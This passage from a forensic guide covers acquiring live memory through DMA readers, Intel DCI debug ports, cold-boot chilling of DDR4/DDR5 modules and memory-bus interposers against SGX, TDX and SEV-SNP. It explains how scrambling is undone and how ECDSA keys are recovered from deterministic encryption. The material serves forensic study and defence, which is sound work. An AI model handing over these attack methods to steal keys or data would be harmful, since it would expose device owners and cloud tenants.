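Nocker cites Apple documentation that says a device trying to read outside its assigned memory on a Mac with Apple's own processor causes a kernel panic, a deliberate crash of the operating system. The examiner would then lose the memory they were trying to copy. Microsoft says the protection on its Surface computers shuts the machine down and wipes its memory if it detects tampering with the removable drive. An examiner should look up the exact model before opening the case or connecting a reader.

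### Default settings on Windows, Mac and Linux

Intel designed its IOMMU to let virtual machines use devices directly without reaching each other's memory. Operating systems later adopted it as a defence against malicious devices, but for years many computers had the hardware without using it. In *Public FPGA based DMA attacking*, a talk at the end of 2017, Frisk said that IOMMUs "are there but they might not be used".

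Microsoft added Kernel DMA Protection to Windows in 2018. According to Microsoft's *Kernel DMA Protection*, the feature turns on automatically on every system that supports it. If a new device's driver works with the IOMMU, Windows starts the device and confines it to its assigned memory. If the driver doesn't, Windows by default blocks the device until an authorised user signs in or unlocks the screen. Once started, the device keeps working even if the user locks the screen again.

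Support depends on the computer's manufacturer as well as on Windows. Microsoft's *Kernel DMA Protection (Memory Access Protection) for OEMs* requires manufacturers to put every device capable of DMA behind an IOMMU that is on by default. The firmware must also protect memory while the computer starts, and record in the TPM if the protection is off. Microsoft aims to cover Thunderbolt ports and easily accessible internal slots, such as the M.2 slots that hold drives.

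An examiner can therefore expect the protection to be active on a recent business laptop running Windows 11. Microsoft confirms this for its newer Surface for Business models. There are several exceptions:

- Microsoft lists the Pro, Enterprise and Education editions of Windows as supporting the feature, but not Home.
- The feature doesn't cover FireWire, PC Card, CardBus or ExpressCard.
- It doesn't work before Windows has loaded, when only the firmware can protect the machine.
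- It may be off because someone disabled the IOMMU in the firmware settings, or because the computer doesn't support it.

Nocker says his earlier tests found that the protection was not on by default on every Windows system. This doesn't contradict Microsoft, whose statement applies only to supported machines. Under the US military's security checklist for Windows 11, administrators must check for an explicit setting rather than rely on the default. STIG Viewer's *Windows 11 Kernel (Direct Memory Access) DMA Protection must be enabled* (2026) reproduces the entry, dated 19 May 2026.

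According to ufrisk, Macs use the IOMMU by default unless someone turns the protection off in recovery mode. Nocker says Apple's policy on Intel-based Macs is to refuse every DMA request that the system has not explicitly allowed.

Linux has no single default for blocking DMA, because each distribution builds its own kernel and chooses its own startup options. The published evidence is thin and contradictory. ufrisk says recent versions block DMA by default, while Rabin (2024), in *Direct Memory Access (DMA) attacks. Risks, techniques, and mitigations in hardware hacking*, says many distributions are vulnerable by default. Rabin opened a Dell desktop running Kali Linux from a USB drive and used PCILeech to read and write its memory. This test shows that one configuration was vulnerable in 2024, but it is weak evidence about the popular server distributions in 2026. The examiner needs to know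 a particular machine's kernel version, startup options and firmware settings, which a login screen doesn't show.

### Research on weaknesses in the protection

*Thunderclap* (2019) tested several operating systems with a device that behaved like a working network adapter, and found that their IOMMU protections fell short even when active. A network adapter needs to share some memory with its driver, and that shared memory exposed more than it should have. The researchers could extract private data, including unencrypted network traffic, and take control of the kernel. Operating system vendors worked with them on fixes and have since released substantial improvements, so the results are a poor guide to a fully updated machine in 2026. They do show that a working IOMMU restricts a device only as tightly as the mappings the software creates.

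Thunderspy, which Ruytenberg published in 2020, is a set of vulnerabilities that, according to Nocker, practically broke the security of Thunderbolt 3 and allowed DMA access to memory. They undermined Security Levels, Thunderbolt's own system for approving devices. Microsoft (2020) replied that Kernel DMA Protection would still block such an attack on its Secured-core PCs, which have extra hardware and firmware protections. This is plausible because the IOMMU check is separate from Thunderbolt's approval of the device, but the reply does not cover older computers that rely on Thunderbolt's approval alone.

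*IO-Trust* (Atamli, Petracca and Crowcroft, 2019) presents a method for copying the memory of a cloud server whose operating system might be compromised. Malicious software could alter the IOMMU's tables because they are in the server's own memory, so an examiner shouldn't have to trust them. The method uses a PCIe device to acquire physical memory without depending on those tables, even when an IOMMU is in use.

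They argued that on some platforms direct memory access is a useful tool for investigators rather than a vulnerability. That is reasonable if the server's owner controls which devices are installed. But a malicious device could use the same access, which gives manufacturers a reason to remove it, so an examiner can't assume a given machine will allow it.

### How far these protections have closed the DMA route

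Segal and colleagues write in a background passage of their paper on firmware forensics that DMA protections have "largely mitigated" hardware acquisition. They cite another work for this claim and did not test any machines themselves. The defaults on Macs and recent business laptops support the claim, but there is evidence that the protection is absent, disabled or faulty on some computers.

In December 2025, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, reported that some motherboards from ASRock, ASUS, GIGABYTE and MSI indicated that DMA protection was active when the IOMMU had not been properly switched on (*Vulnerability in UEFI firmware modules prevents IOMMU initialization on some UEFI-based motherboards*, 2025). A PCIe device could therefore read or change memory before the operating system's defences loaded. The affected ASUS boards covered 13 Intel chipset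 series. The manufacturers began releasing firmware updates. Supermicro, a server manufacturer, said its firmware was not affected, and CERT/CC listed the status of Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Lenovo as unknown.

This flaw is of limited use to an examiner because it exists only while the computer is starting. The examiner would have to restart a running machine to use it, and much of the memory they want might be lost. The flaw matters more as a warning that a firmware screen may show DMA protection as on when it isn't.

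No survey appears to have measured how many computers in use still allow DMA acquisition. "Largely mitigated" is probably accurate for a locked business laptop made in the last few years, and an examiner should expect a DMA reader to fail there. That description is much less certain for older PCs, home computers, custom-built desktops and Linux servers, where the outcome depends on choices about the hardware, firmware and operating system.

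On a locked machine, the examiner can't open the Windows settings page that shows whether the protection is on, but they can identify the model, its age and its ports, and check what the manufacturer says about each. If the machine belongs to an organisation that bought many identical ones, its administrators can check the setting on another, and the examiner can try the reader there first. A crash there destroys no evidence, though the suspect machine may respond differently if someone has changed its settings.

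## Reading memory through debug ports or after a power cut

If an IOMMU blocks the DMA reader, or the machine has nowhere to attach one, an examiner has two main ways to read memory without relying on the host's software. They can halt the processor through a debug port and read memory while it is stopped, or cut the power, restore it quickly and copy whatever the memory chips still hold.

### How a debug port reads memory

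JTAG, named after the Joint Test Action Group, is a standard way to test and debug chips that are already on a circuit board. A chip that supports it has a test access port with four required lines, which carry data in, data out, a clock signal and a signal that selects what the port does. Depending on the chip, a debugger attached to these lines can halt the processor and read its registers and memory.

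Latzo traces the use of JTAG in forensics to a 2006 study that copied the memory of an embedded device. Finding the right pins can take work, because manufacturers who want to prevent reverse engineering leave them unlabelled or spread them across the board. On PCs, JTAG required a special motherboard port and expensive equipment until 2015, when Intel introduced the Direct Connect Interface (DCI) with its Skylake processors. DCI provides JTAG debugging through a USB 3 port, using a slightly modified cable and Intel's debugging software, so the examiner doesn't have to open the case.

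Latzo's tool, DCILeech, uses this interface to copy memory:

1. The examiner connects the cable to the target's USB 3 port. The port leads to the chipset, where a JTAG handler connects to the test access ports of the processor and other components.
2. PCILeech, running on the examiner's side, connects to DCILeech, which immediately halts the target's processor.
3. PCILeech requests a range of physical addresses. DCILeech reads them through Intel's debugging software and returns the contents.
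4. The examiner can then let the processor continue.

While the processor is halted, the operating system can't interfere, and the image shows memory at a single moment, although the system may have been halfway through an update. The examiner can also read the processor's registers, which a copy of memory doesn't include. This matters if a disk encryption program keeps its key only in registers.

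Latzo tested DCILeech on a Fujitsu desktop running Linux and compared its memory image with one made by the software tool LiME. About 19 per cent of the pages differed, but only 3.8 per cent of the bytes. Some difference was inevitable, because Linux was still running and writing to memory while LiME made its copy. The comparison suggests that DCILeech reads the right values, but comparing two DCILeech copies made during the same halt would have been a more direct test. Latzo expects such copies to be identical but gives no figures for them.

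### Eleven days for a workstation

DCILeech copied about 70 KiB per second, so copying 1 GiB takes a little over four hours. Latzo restricted the test machine to 1 GiB of its 8 GiB for this reason. At the same rate, copying 64 GiB would take about 11 days, and copying a server's 1 TiB would take nearly six months. The target also crashed regularly during long copies.

The port is too slow to copy all the memory of most current machines, but it is fast enough for small amounts of data. An examiner who knows where to look could copy 10 MiB in about two and a half minutes. Latzo also suggests using DCI to save the registers and a few pages of memory, then loading a faster copying program into those pages. The original operating system would stay stopped while the program ran. Latzo had not built this, and it would lose the advantage of running no code on the target.

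The greater obstacle is getting a working port. Latzo lists four possibilities:

- The machine already has DCI enabled, which is a security vulnerability.
- The examiner enables it with commands in the firmware's shell. These commands did not work on Latzo's test machine.
- The examiner writes modified firmware to the motherboard's flash chip.
- The examiner exploits a flaw in the firmware.

Most of these require a restart, so DCI is mainly useful on machines that someone prepared before the incident. Preparation can be quick, since other researchers modified a computer's firmware in about four minutes. But a machine with DCI enabled is open to anyone with the cable, and Latzo advises against enabling it by default for forensic readiness.

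### Why memory chips hold data without power

Main memory uses dynamic RAM (DRAM), which stores each bit in a tiny capacitor that is either charged or uncharged. The charge leaks away, so the memory controller, the hardware that manages the chips, must keep refreshing the cells by reading their values and writing them back. In *Lest We Remember*, Halderman, Schoen and colleagues (2008) explain that manufacturers set the refresh interval to make errors extremely rare. A cell that misses a refresh will almost certainly still hold the right value, and most cells can hold theirs for thousands of times the normal interval.

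When the power goes off, each DRAM cell gradually decays to its ground state, which is 0 or 1 depending on whether one side of its capacitor is wired to ground or to power. Remanence is the survival of data during this decay. Cold slows the decay, and Halderman and colleagues cite a 1978 experiment in which a DRAM chip cooled with liquid nitrogen kept all its data for a week without refreshing.

To measure remanence, researchers fill memory with a pseudorandom pattern, cut the power, restore it and count the wrong bits. Completely decayed memory has an error rate of about 50 per cent, because half the bits match the pattern by chance.

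Halderman and colleagues tested six computers dating from 1999 to 2007. At operating temperatures between 25.5 °C and 44.1 °C, the fastest lost all its data after about 2.5 seconds without power, and the slowest after an average of 35 seconds. The 35-second figure may be too low, because a separate comparison in the paper found that the 1999 machine's uncooled memory had an error rate of 41 per cent after a minute, so a little information remained. Newer memory generally decayed faster, which the researchers attributed to its denser cells.

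They then cooled the memory of four of the machines to about −50 °C by spraying it with compressed-air duster from an upside-down can. Typically, fewer than 1 per cent of the bits decayed in ten minutes without power. They also kept a module from the 1999 machine in liquid nitrogen for an hour. When they returned it to the computer, 0.17 per cent of the bits in the test region were wrong.

### Restarting the computer or moving its memory

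After a power cut, the examiner can start a small copying program on the original computer or move the memory modules to another one. Either way, the memory controller resumes refreshing the chips when the computer starts, which stops the decay. Data may be lost in the seconds before that, but the copying does not have to be fast.

Halderman and colleagues kept their copying programs to about 10 KB so they would overwrite as little memory as possible. One sent 1 GB over a network in about 30 seconds, and another saved the same amount to a USB flash drive in about four minutes. At the network rate, copying 64 GiB would take about half an hour.

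Restarting the computer in place is simpler. If the examiner uses the operating system's restart command, the memory stays powered and its contents do not decay, but software can erase sensitive data first. 3mdeb's *ram-wipe against RAM attacks* (2025) evaluates a program designed to do this for Kicksecure, a security-focused Linux project. Such a program cannot run if the examiner uses the reset switch or briefly cuts the power instead.

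The firmware can still defeat the attempt when the machine restarts, by wiping memory or preventing the examiner's program from starting. Kicksecure's *Cold Boot Attack Defense* notes that a firmware password can easily block a restart from a USB drive. Even firmware that does neither overwrites some memory with its own code and data, typically a few megabytes on the machines from 2008.

Error-correcting memory (ECC), which is common in servers, is a more serious problem because an examiner who restarts the machine should expect to destroy the evidence. ECC memory stores extra bits that let the memory controller detect errors. 3mdeb's *Conclusions from RAM data remanence tests* explains that reading this memory before anything has written to it would produce errors and halt the machine. To prevent this, the firmware fills all of it with a fixed pattern, usually zeros, at every start. Halderman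 and colleagues found no setting to turn this off on the machines they examined.

Moving the memory modules to a second computer avoids the original computer's firmware. SEC Consult's *A Primer on Cold Boot Attacks Against Embedded Systems* describes the typical approach. The examiner opens the running computer and cools its modules, then cuts the power, moves the modules quickly while keeping them cold, and starts the copying program on the second computer. Halderman and colleagues point out that even ECC modules can be read this way if the second computer supports them and doesn't wipe memory when it starts.

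The second computer must also arrange memory the same way as the original. Memory controllers spread neighbouring addresses across different chips, and often across different modules, to improve speed. According to 3mdeb's *Research of RAM data remanence times* (2024), the arrangement can change with the firmware version, its settings and the modules installed. An examiner who puts the modules in the wrong slots may read the data in the wrong order. A laptop with one module is therefore much easier to read than a server with 16, each of which has to stay cold until it is back in a slot.

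Neither method allows a second attempt on the same data, so it makes sense to practise on an identical machine. A guide from CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, describes a test that involves filling memory with copies of the word "ARGON", restarting the machine and searching for surviving copies. If there are none, the firmware may have cleared the memory or the data may have decayed too fast, and cooling or moving the modules may still work.

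### Tests on DDR4 and DDR5

The 2008 measurements are a poor guide to current computers, which mostly use DDR4 or DDR5 memory. The firmware company 3mdeb tested 12 modules of these types at room temperature, three in each of four computers. A privacy advocacy group funded the work to find out how long data survives after a computer is turned off.

3mdeb's *Research of RAM data remanence times, part 2* (2025) reports most of the results. The table below shows the error rates when the testers cut the power and restored it as quickly as they could. The figure for the longest-lasting module comes from the 2024 tests.

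| Computer | Error rate of each module |
|---|---|
| DDR4 laptop | 8%, 48%, 50% |
| DDR5 laptop | 43%, 50%, 50% |
| DDR4 desktop | 0.1%, 50%, 50% |
| DDR5 desktop | 50%, 50%, 50% |

Nine of the 12 modules had lost almost everything by the time the computer could read them. The main exception was a 4 GB Kingston module in the DDR4 desktop. Its error rate was 6 per cent after ten seconds without power, 23 per cent after 30 and 46 per cent after a minute, and it lost everything after about two minutes. An 8 GB module from the same Kingston product line lost its data almost immediately, so an examiner can't predict the result from the brand or the memory generation.

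Some modules kept more data after a normal shutdown than after a sudden power cut, but only for a few seconds. 3mdeb concluded that the difference does not matter in practice and that most modules hold nothing useful after ten seconds. The researchers ran each series only once and did not control the temperature precisely, so the individual percentages are rough. One DDR5 laptop module had error rates of 36 to 41 per cent in its best runs in 2024 and nearly 50 per cent when they tested it again.

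3mdeb did not cool any of the modules. Yitbarek, Aga and colleagues (2017), in *Cold Boot Attacks are Still Hot*, tested five DDR3 and two DDR4 modules with and without cooling. The modules lost a significant fraction of their data within three seconds when uncooled, but kept 90 to 99 per cent during a transfer of about five seconds when cooled to about −25 °C. Cooling can therefore preserve data in DDR4 modules that would otherwise be unreadable, though two modules are a very small sample. Neither group tested cooled DDR5.

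### How much damage an image can tolerate

Text in a memory image can be hard to read even when 90 per cent of the bits are intact. A character of plain text usually occupies eight bits, so if the errors fall at random, the chance that all eight are correct is 0.9⁸, or about 43 per cent. 3mdeb simulated this with a short English sentence and found the result almost unintelligible. A bitmap picture was still recognisable at higher error rates, because a viewer can ignore many wrong pixels.

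Larger structures are more likely to contain an error. The examiner needs the page tables to reassemble each program's memory, and each entry in these tables has 64 bits on a current PC. If errors fell at random, a 1 per cent bit error rate would leave about 53 per cent of the entries undamaged, and a 10 per cent rate would leave only about one in 850. In practice, errors aren't entirely random, and some entries will remain usable despite a wrong bit. But a transfer that preserves fragments of text may still contain too many errors for an ordinary analysis of running programs. Encryption keys are an important exception, because programs often store related values that help an examiner repair them.

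### Memory scrambling

Even a perfectly preserved memory module may appear to contain random data, because many memory controllers for DDR3 and later memory scramble data before storing it. Engineers introduced scrambling to avoid electrical problems caused by long runs of identical bits, but it also hides the contents from anyone who moves the module to another computer.

The controller combines each block of data with a pseudorandom key using XOR, an operation that gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. Applying the same key again restores the data. For example, if the data byte is 0x41 and the key byte is 0x9C, the module stores 0xDD, and combining 0xDD with 0x9C gives 0x41. The key depends on the physical address and on a number that the firmware usually changes each time the computer starts.

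If the examiner reads the module after a restart, the controller applies a new key to data that it scrambled with the old one. Writing D for the data, K₁ for the old key and K₂ for the new one, the examiner receives:

D ⊕ K₁ ⊕ K₂

On the Intel DDR3 systems that researchers had studied, K₁ ⊕ K₂ was the same for every 64-byte block, so an examiner needed only one combined key to unscramble the whole image. In *Lest We Forget*, Bauer, Gruhn and Freiling (2016) showed how to do this with at most 128 bytes of known content, then reduced this to 50 bytes for a system with two memory channels.

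Intel strengthened the scrambler for DDR4. Yitbarek and colleagues found that Skylake processors used 4,096 keys for each memory channel, compared with 16 on the earlier systems, and that the old and new keys no longer combined into a single one. They recovered the keys from blocks that had originally contained only zeros, since combining zero with a key gives the key itself. Such blocks are common in memory, and the keys follow regular patterns that a program can recognise even if a few bits have decayed. They needed less than 16 MB of an image to find all the keys, even on a heavily loaded system.

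Yitbarek and colleagues demonstrated the full procedure by moving a cooled DDR4 module to another computer and recovering the key to an encrypted drive. The second computer's scrambler could stay on, but its processor had to be of the same generation as the first's. Their results cover Skylake processors from 2015, and later scramblers may need a new analysis. Full memory encryption is much harder to defeat because it uses a strong cipher, so a block of zeros doesn't reveal the key.

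Scrambling also makes 3mdeb's results for the DDR5 desktop ambiguous. If the scrambling keys changed when the power came back, perfectly preserved data would have shown the same 50 per cent error rate as decayed data. 3mdeb used customised firmware to turn off memory encryption on this machine, but doesn't mention the scrambler in its account. The results for the other three computers aren't ambiguous in this way, because each returned at least some recognisable data.

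### Soldered memory and data inside the processor

Many phones, thin laptops and industrial controllers have memory chips soldered to the board, so the examiner has no modules to move. If the firmware allows it, the examiner can restart the device from other media. *SRAM Has No Chill* describes FROST, an earlier method that resets an embedded device this way while preserving its memory. If the firmware doesn't allow this, someone has to remove the chips or connect to them directly.

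In *Ice Ice Baby*, Cui (2023) presented a machine that automates this for soldered DDR1, DDR2 and DDR3 chips. It can read several chips at once, which is necessary on devices that spread the bits of each word across them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Robot Steals RAM Data by Freezing Chips in Chilling Cybersecurity Demo*, a piston presses the frozen chips into a soft, conductive socket connected to a reader. The machine worked on a Siemens industrial controller and a Cisco office phone. Soldered memory can therefore be read, but few examiners will have the equipment or a spare device to practise on.

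A power cut also destroys the contents of the processor's registers and caches, which use a different kind of memory called static RAM (SRAM). *SRAM Has No Chill* describes a test in which a Raspberry Pi 4 was cooled to −40 °C and lost power for a few milliseconds. About half the bits in its data cache were wrong afterwards, so essentially nothing had survived. The paper also presents Volt Boot, a method that uses an external power supply to keep the on-chip memory alive while the rest of the processor restarts. On three boards with ARM processors, it recovered data without errors when nothing else had overwritten the data. The method requires access to the right power connection on the board and doesn't help once all the power has been cut.

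### Choosing between the methods

As with Ana's laptop, an examiner should normally try DMA first and cut the power last. If there is reason to think someone enabled a debug port, it is worth checking for one before cutting the power. If the machine has ECC memory or its firmware wipes memory, moving the modules is more likely to work than restarting in place. The times in the table are for 64 GiB of memory.

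| Method | Preparation | Copying time | Disturbance | Main cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMA with an FPGA reader | A suitable port or slot | About 1 to 13 minutes | The host keeps changing memory during the copy, and an invalid read may crash it | The IOMMU blocks the reader |
| Debug port (Intel DCI) | Enabling the port, usually before the incident | About 11 days | The processor stops, but the copy doesn't change memory | The port is off |
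| Power cut, then restart in place | A small copying program that the firmware will start | About 30 minutes at the 2008 network rate | The session ends, some bits may decay, and startup overwrites part of memory | The data decays or the firmware wipes it |
| Power cut, then move the modules | Cooling spray and a compatible second computer | About 30 minutes at the same rate, plus the transfer | The session ends, some bits decay, and the second computer's startup overwrites part of memory | The data decays during the move, or the memory is soldered |

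## What can be read when memory is encrypted

If a processor encrypts its memory, an examiner who moves a cooled memory module to another computer copies only encrypted data. A device that requests the same data through the original processor may still receive it decrypted.

What an examiner can read also depends on the type of encryption. Whole-memory encryption protects against people who get hold of the memory chips or the wiring. Confidential computing is also meant to stop the host's owner and operating system from reading the memory of a protected program or virtual machine.

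### Where the processor encrypts data and keeps the key

Intel's whole-memory encryption is called Total Memory Encryption (TME), and AMD's is Secure Memory Encryption (SME). According to *YAVIN* (2026), a paper on computing inside memory chips, both place the encryption engine in the memory controller and use the standard AES cipher in XTS mode.

*AMD SEV-SNP*, a technical primer from Confidential.ai (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), describes the path data takes through an AMD processor. The registers and caches hold plaintext. The memory controller encrypts data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it when it returns. Encrypting the caches as well would make every access unacceptably slow.

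SME uses one key for the whole machine, whereas AMD's confidential computing gives each virtual machine its own key. The AMD Secure Processor, a separate processor on the same chip with its own firmware, generates each key at random and loads it into the memory controller over a connection that the main processor's software can't use. It encrypts the key before storing a copy in main memory. Even an examiner with full control of the host's kernel therefore can't read the key.

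Unlike disk encryption, memory encryption needs no recovery key, because nobody expects the data to outlast the session. An examiner who saves an encrypted memory image hoping to find the key later will probably never be able to read it.

### Whole-memory encryption and confidential virtual machines

Under whole-memory encryption, the controller decrypts data for any software that has permission to read it. Asad and colleagues say SME protects against stolen memory modules, probes on the memory bus (the wiring between processor and memory) and attempts to read the chips after a power cut. It doesn't protect against software on the host, so an administrator can run an ordinary acquisition tool and get a readable image.

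Confidential virtual machines are for people who rent computers from a cloud provider and don't want to trust the provider's software. The main products are Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. Both treat the hypervisor, which runs the virtual machines, as a possible attacker. Intel's older SGX protects an enclave, a region of memory belonging to one program.

AMD developed its protection in stages, so what an examiner can read depends on the server's age. The first version, SEV, encrypted a virtual machine's memory but left its registers readable each time the hypervisor took over. An examiner who controls the hypervisor on such a server could therefore read the registers, which might contain a key. SEV-ES prevented this by encrypting the registers too. SEV-SNP kept that encryption and added a table recording which virtual machine owns each page of physical memory, which the processor checks to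 stop the hypervisor from secretly swapping or altering pages.

The table below shows what each method should return. The entries for DMA and debug ports under whole-memory encryption are inferred from the memory controller's position, so results on a particular model may differ.

| Method | Whole-memory encryption | Confidential virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
| Removed memory module | Ciphertext | Ciphertext |
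| Probe on the memory bus | Ciphertext and the addresses in use | Ciphertext and the addresses in use |
| DMA device | Plaintext, if the IOMMU allows the read | Shared pages only |
| Debug port | Plaintext, if the port works | Probably nothing readable |
| Software tool in the host's kernel | Plaintext | Ciphertext or nothing, except for shared pages |
| Software tool inside the virtual machine | Plaintext | Plaintext |

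A removed module contains ciphertext because the key stays in the original processor. On AMD machines, however, the operating system or hypervisor chooses which pages SME encrypts, so some pages may be unencrypted even if the processor supports memory encryption.

A probe on the bus also records addresses. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) explains that neither SGX nor SEV encrypts them, because the memory chips need readable addresses to find the data. So the probe can show which locations a program uses and when, even if the contents remain secret.

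A DMA request from a PCIe device reaches memory through the processor's memory controller, which can decrypt the data before returning it. On an AMD machine that encrypts selected pages, the request may need to carry the address bit that marks a page as encrypted. Without that bit, the device could receive ciphertext.

DMA is much less useful against a confidential virtual machine. Under SEV-SNP, the IOMMU checks the page ownership table and blocks any device that tries to read a private page. The virtual machine shares a few pages with the hypervisor and devices, mainly as buffers for network and drive traffic. An examiner can read these buffers, but the virtual machine may have encrypted their contents first. Newer AMD processors let approved devices read private pages, but a device must first prove its identity to the virtual machine, whose owner would have no reason to approve a forensic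 reader.

A debug port reads memory through the processor, which decrypts the data, so the port should return plaintext even when all of memory is encrypted. Reading a confidential virtual machine's memory this way would defeat the product's purpose, so the manufacturer has probably blocked it.

### Same value, same address, same ciphertext

The weakness that researchers exploited in 2025 is that this encryption is deterministic: if the processor writes the same value to the same address under the same key, it always produces the same ciphertext. AES works on blocks of 16 bytes. For each block, the controller derives a number called a tweak from the physical address. If P is the plaintext, T the tweak and E the AES operation with key K, the ciphertext C is:

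C = E_K(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

The tweak makes the same value encrypt differently at different addresses, so an examiner can't find blocks of zeros by their repeated ciphertext, as Yitbarek and colleagues could with scrambled memory. But the tweak for a given address doesn't change while the key stays the same.

Suppose a program records whether a payment is DENIED or PAID, and pads the word to fill a block. The ciphertexts here are invented and shortened:

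| Time | Physical address | Value | Ciphertext |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 0x7F2C1A10 | DENIED | 8E41… |
| 9:01 | 0x7F2C1A10 | PAID | 27D0… |
| 9:02 | 0x7F2C1A10 | DENIED | 8E41… |
| 9:02 | 0x7F2C1A20 | DENIED | B51C… |

Somebody watching the first address can tell that the 9:02 value matches the 9:00 value, but not what the value is. If they find out that the program stored DENIED at 9:00, they can recognise it whenever it appears at that address again. By collecting more pairs of ciphertext and plaintext, they can build a dictionary that translates one into the other.

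A dictionary works only if the block has few possible values, because it needs an entry for each one. A block of random data has 2¹²⁸ possible values, far too many to list. Documents and photographs also vary too much for this method to recover them in bulk.

Some cryptographic keys are more vulnerable, because the processor handles them in small pieces. In ECDSA, a common way to sign data, the computer chooses a secret number k for each signature. A typical program processes k a few bits at a time and looks up a precomputed value for each group. With groups of four bits, there are only 16 values to recognise, so an observer with a dictionary can recover k piece by piece. If the signature is the pair (r, s), the hash of the signed data is h and n is a public constant, the private key d follows from:

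d = r⁻¹(s·k − h) mod n

Intel's earlier SGX design for personal computers resisted this because its tweak changed with every write, but it could protect only a small amount of memory. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, says Intel switched to deterministic encryption as part of raising the limit from 512 MB to 1 TB on servers.

### Three studies with interposers

An interposer is a circuit board placed between a memory module and its slot to observe or alter the signals. In autumn 2025, researchers disclosed three attacks that use interposers: WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail.

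WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, attacked SGX on Intel servers with DDR4 memory using a passive interposer, which records signals without changing them. SecurityWeek reported that the interposer cost less than $1,000 to build from second-hand electronics, and that the researchers broke SGX's attestation. Attestation lets a computer prove to a remote user, with a digital signature, that it is running particular software inside a protected area. Intel confirmed that the method builds a dictionary from values that vary little and can be used against SGX's attestation keys.

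Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, also targeted DDR4 servers, using an active interposer, which alters signals. KU Leuven said the device costs less than 50 euros and works against both Intel and AMD. The interposer makes two physical addresses lead to the same place in the memory chips, which is called aliasing. Software can then use one address to interfere with data that the processor protects at the other. Intel acknowledged that this let the researchers read and write any SGX-protected memory. Battering RAM is therefore much closer to forensic acquisition than WireTap, because it yields plaintext in general and not only selected keys.

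TEE.fail extended WireTap to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Its researchers disclosed it in October 2025 and published it in 2026. An earlier study had put the cost of equipment for watching a memory bus at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000. They tested Intel's fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and AMD's Zen 5 server processors, and obtained three kinds of key:

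- On Intel, they extracted the key that vouches for a machine's attestations. The machine had a fully trusted, up-to-date status at the time. With this key they could forge attestations for both SGX and TDX.
- From an SGX enclave belonging to Secret, a blockchain network, they extracted a private key that gave them the master key protecting the whole network's confidential data.
- On AMD, they extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, while it ran inside a confidential virtual machine.

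The AMD processor had ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's ciphertext. AMD added this feature to block dictionary methods that run in software, but it had no effect on the interposer, which takes the ciphertext directly from the bus.

Someone with a stolen attestation key can convince a remote user that an unprotected computer is a protected one. The user may then send secrets to that computer, where the key's holder can read them. Researchers have demonstrated this with forged attestations for applications that used Nvidia's confidential computing on GPUs. The key doesn't decrypt memory, so an investigator could use it to get new data, but not whatever was in memory when they arrived. Deceiving a remote user also raises legal questions that copying memory doesn't.

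| Study | Target | Equipment cost | What it obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Under $1,000 | SGX attestation keys |
| Battering RAM | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 | Under €50 | Plaintext from any SGX-protected memory |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys and particular application keys |

Battering RAM exposes protected memory in plaintext on SGX. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) also describes TEE.fail as exposing protected memory in plaintext, but this overstates what TEE.fail demonstrated.

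### The need for control of the host

These results may not give an examiner a cheap way into encrypted memory, because the researchers controlled their test machines' software as well as the hardware. An examiner facing a hostile host doesn't control its software.

The dependence is clearest for TEE.fail. Intel requires a DDR5 server to have at least eight memory modules, with 16 channels in total, to run SGX or TDX. The researchers' equipment could record only one channel, so they modified the operating system's kernel to put the data they wanted on that channel. They also had to force the data out of the processor's caches, because an interposer can't record what the processor reads from a cache. They controlled the protected program's execution closely enough to match each recording to a step in its calculation. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) also lists a compromised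 kernel among the requirements and reports that the attack takes three minutes.

WireTap faced similar obstacles. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers slowed the memory traffic and flushed the cache to control the enclave. Although the interposer is passive, flushing the cache at the right moments requires software on the host. The report is less clear about whether that software would have to run in the kernel, but an examiner without a login couldn't start it either way.

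KU Leuven names physical access to the motherboard as the main condition for Battering RAM, and gives data centre maintenance staff as an example of people who have it. But the alias is useful only to software that can choose which physical addresses to read and write. The kernel normally chooses them, so the method also appears to need control of the kernel or hypervisor. An examiner could try using a DMA device to make the reads instead, but the IOMMU might block them, and the three studies don't present this as a tested method.

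Fitting an interposer requires removing a memory module, which on most machines means turning off the power. This erases both the processor's key and the contents of memory, so an interposer can't help with the session that was running when the examiner arrived. It could help only in a later session, after someone had restarted the machine and the protected program had loaded its secrets again. A hostile system might never reload them, or might detect the interruption and behave differently.

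The methods better suit investigations where a server's owner cooperates but a tenant doesn't. The owner controls the hypervisor and can install an interposer before the tenant's virtual machine starts. Even then, copying a full memory image is realistic only with an attack like Battering RAM, and the plaintext it was shown to read was SGX memory on older DDR4 servers.

### Why Intel and AMD do not plan fixes

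Intel and AMD both say that the protection they promise doesn't cover interposers. Intel says it stated in a 2021 publication that its AES-XTS encryption gives limited confidentiality against somebody with physical access and doesn't protect against that person altering or replaying data. It didn't plan to register WireTap or Battering RAM as vulnerabilities in the public CVE list. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) said that the DDR5 study didn't change this position, and named the fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors as the platforms concerned. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said that the company planned no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

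Schneier objects that physical access is what secure enclaves are supposed to protect against. Chuang and colleagues' criticism is narrower. They accept that server products rely on the data centre's operator for physical security, but point out that many applications use these products to avoid trusting the operator. Some blockchain networks, for example, accept a computer from anyone, anywhere, if it presents a valid attestation.

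The manufacturers documented the limit, so they can fairly deny breaking a promise. But as Asad and colleagues acknowledge, the company that runs the hypervisor usually owns the building too. This leaves cloud customers in the odd position of having to distrust the company's software while trusting its staff not to touch the memory slots.

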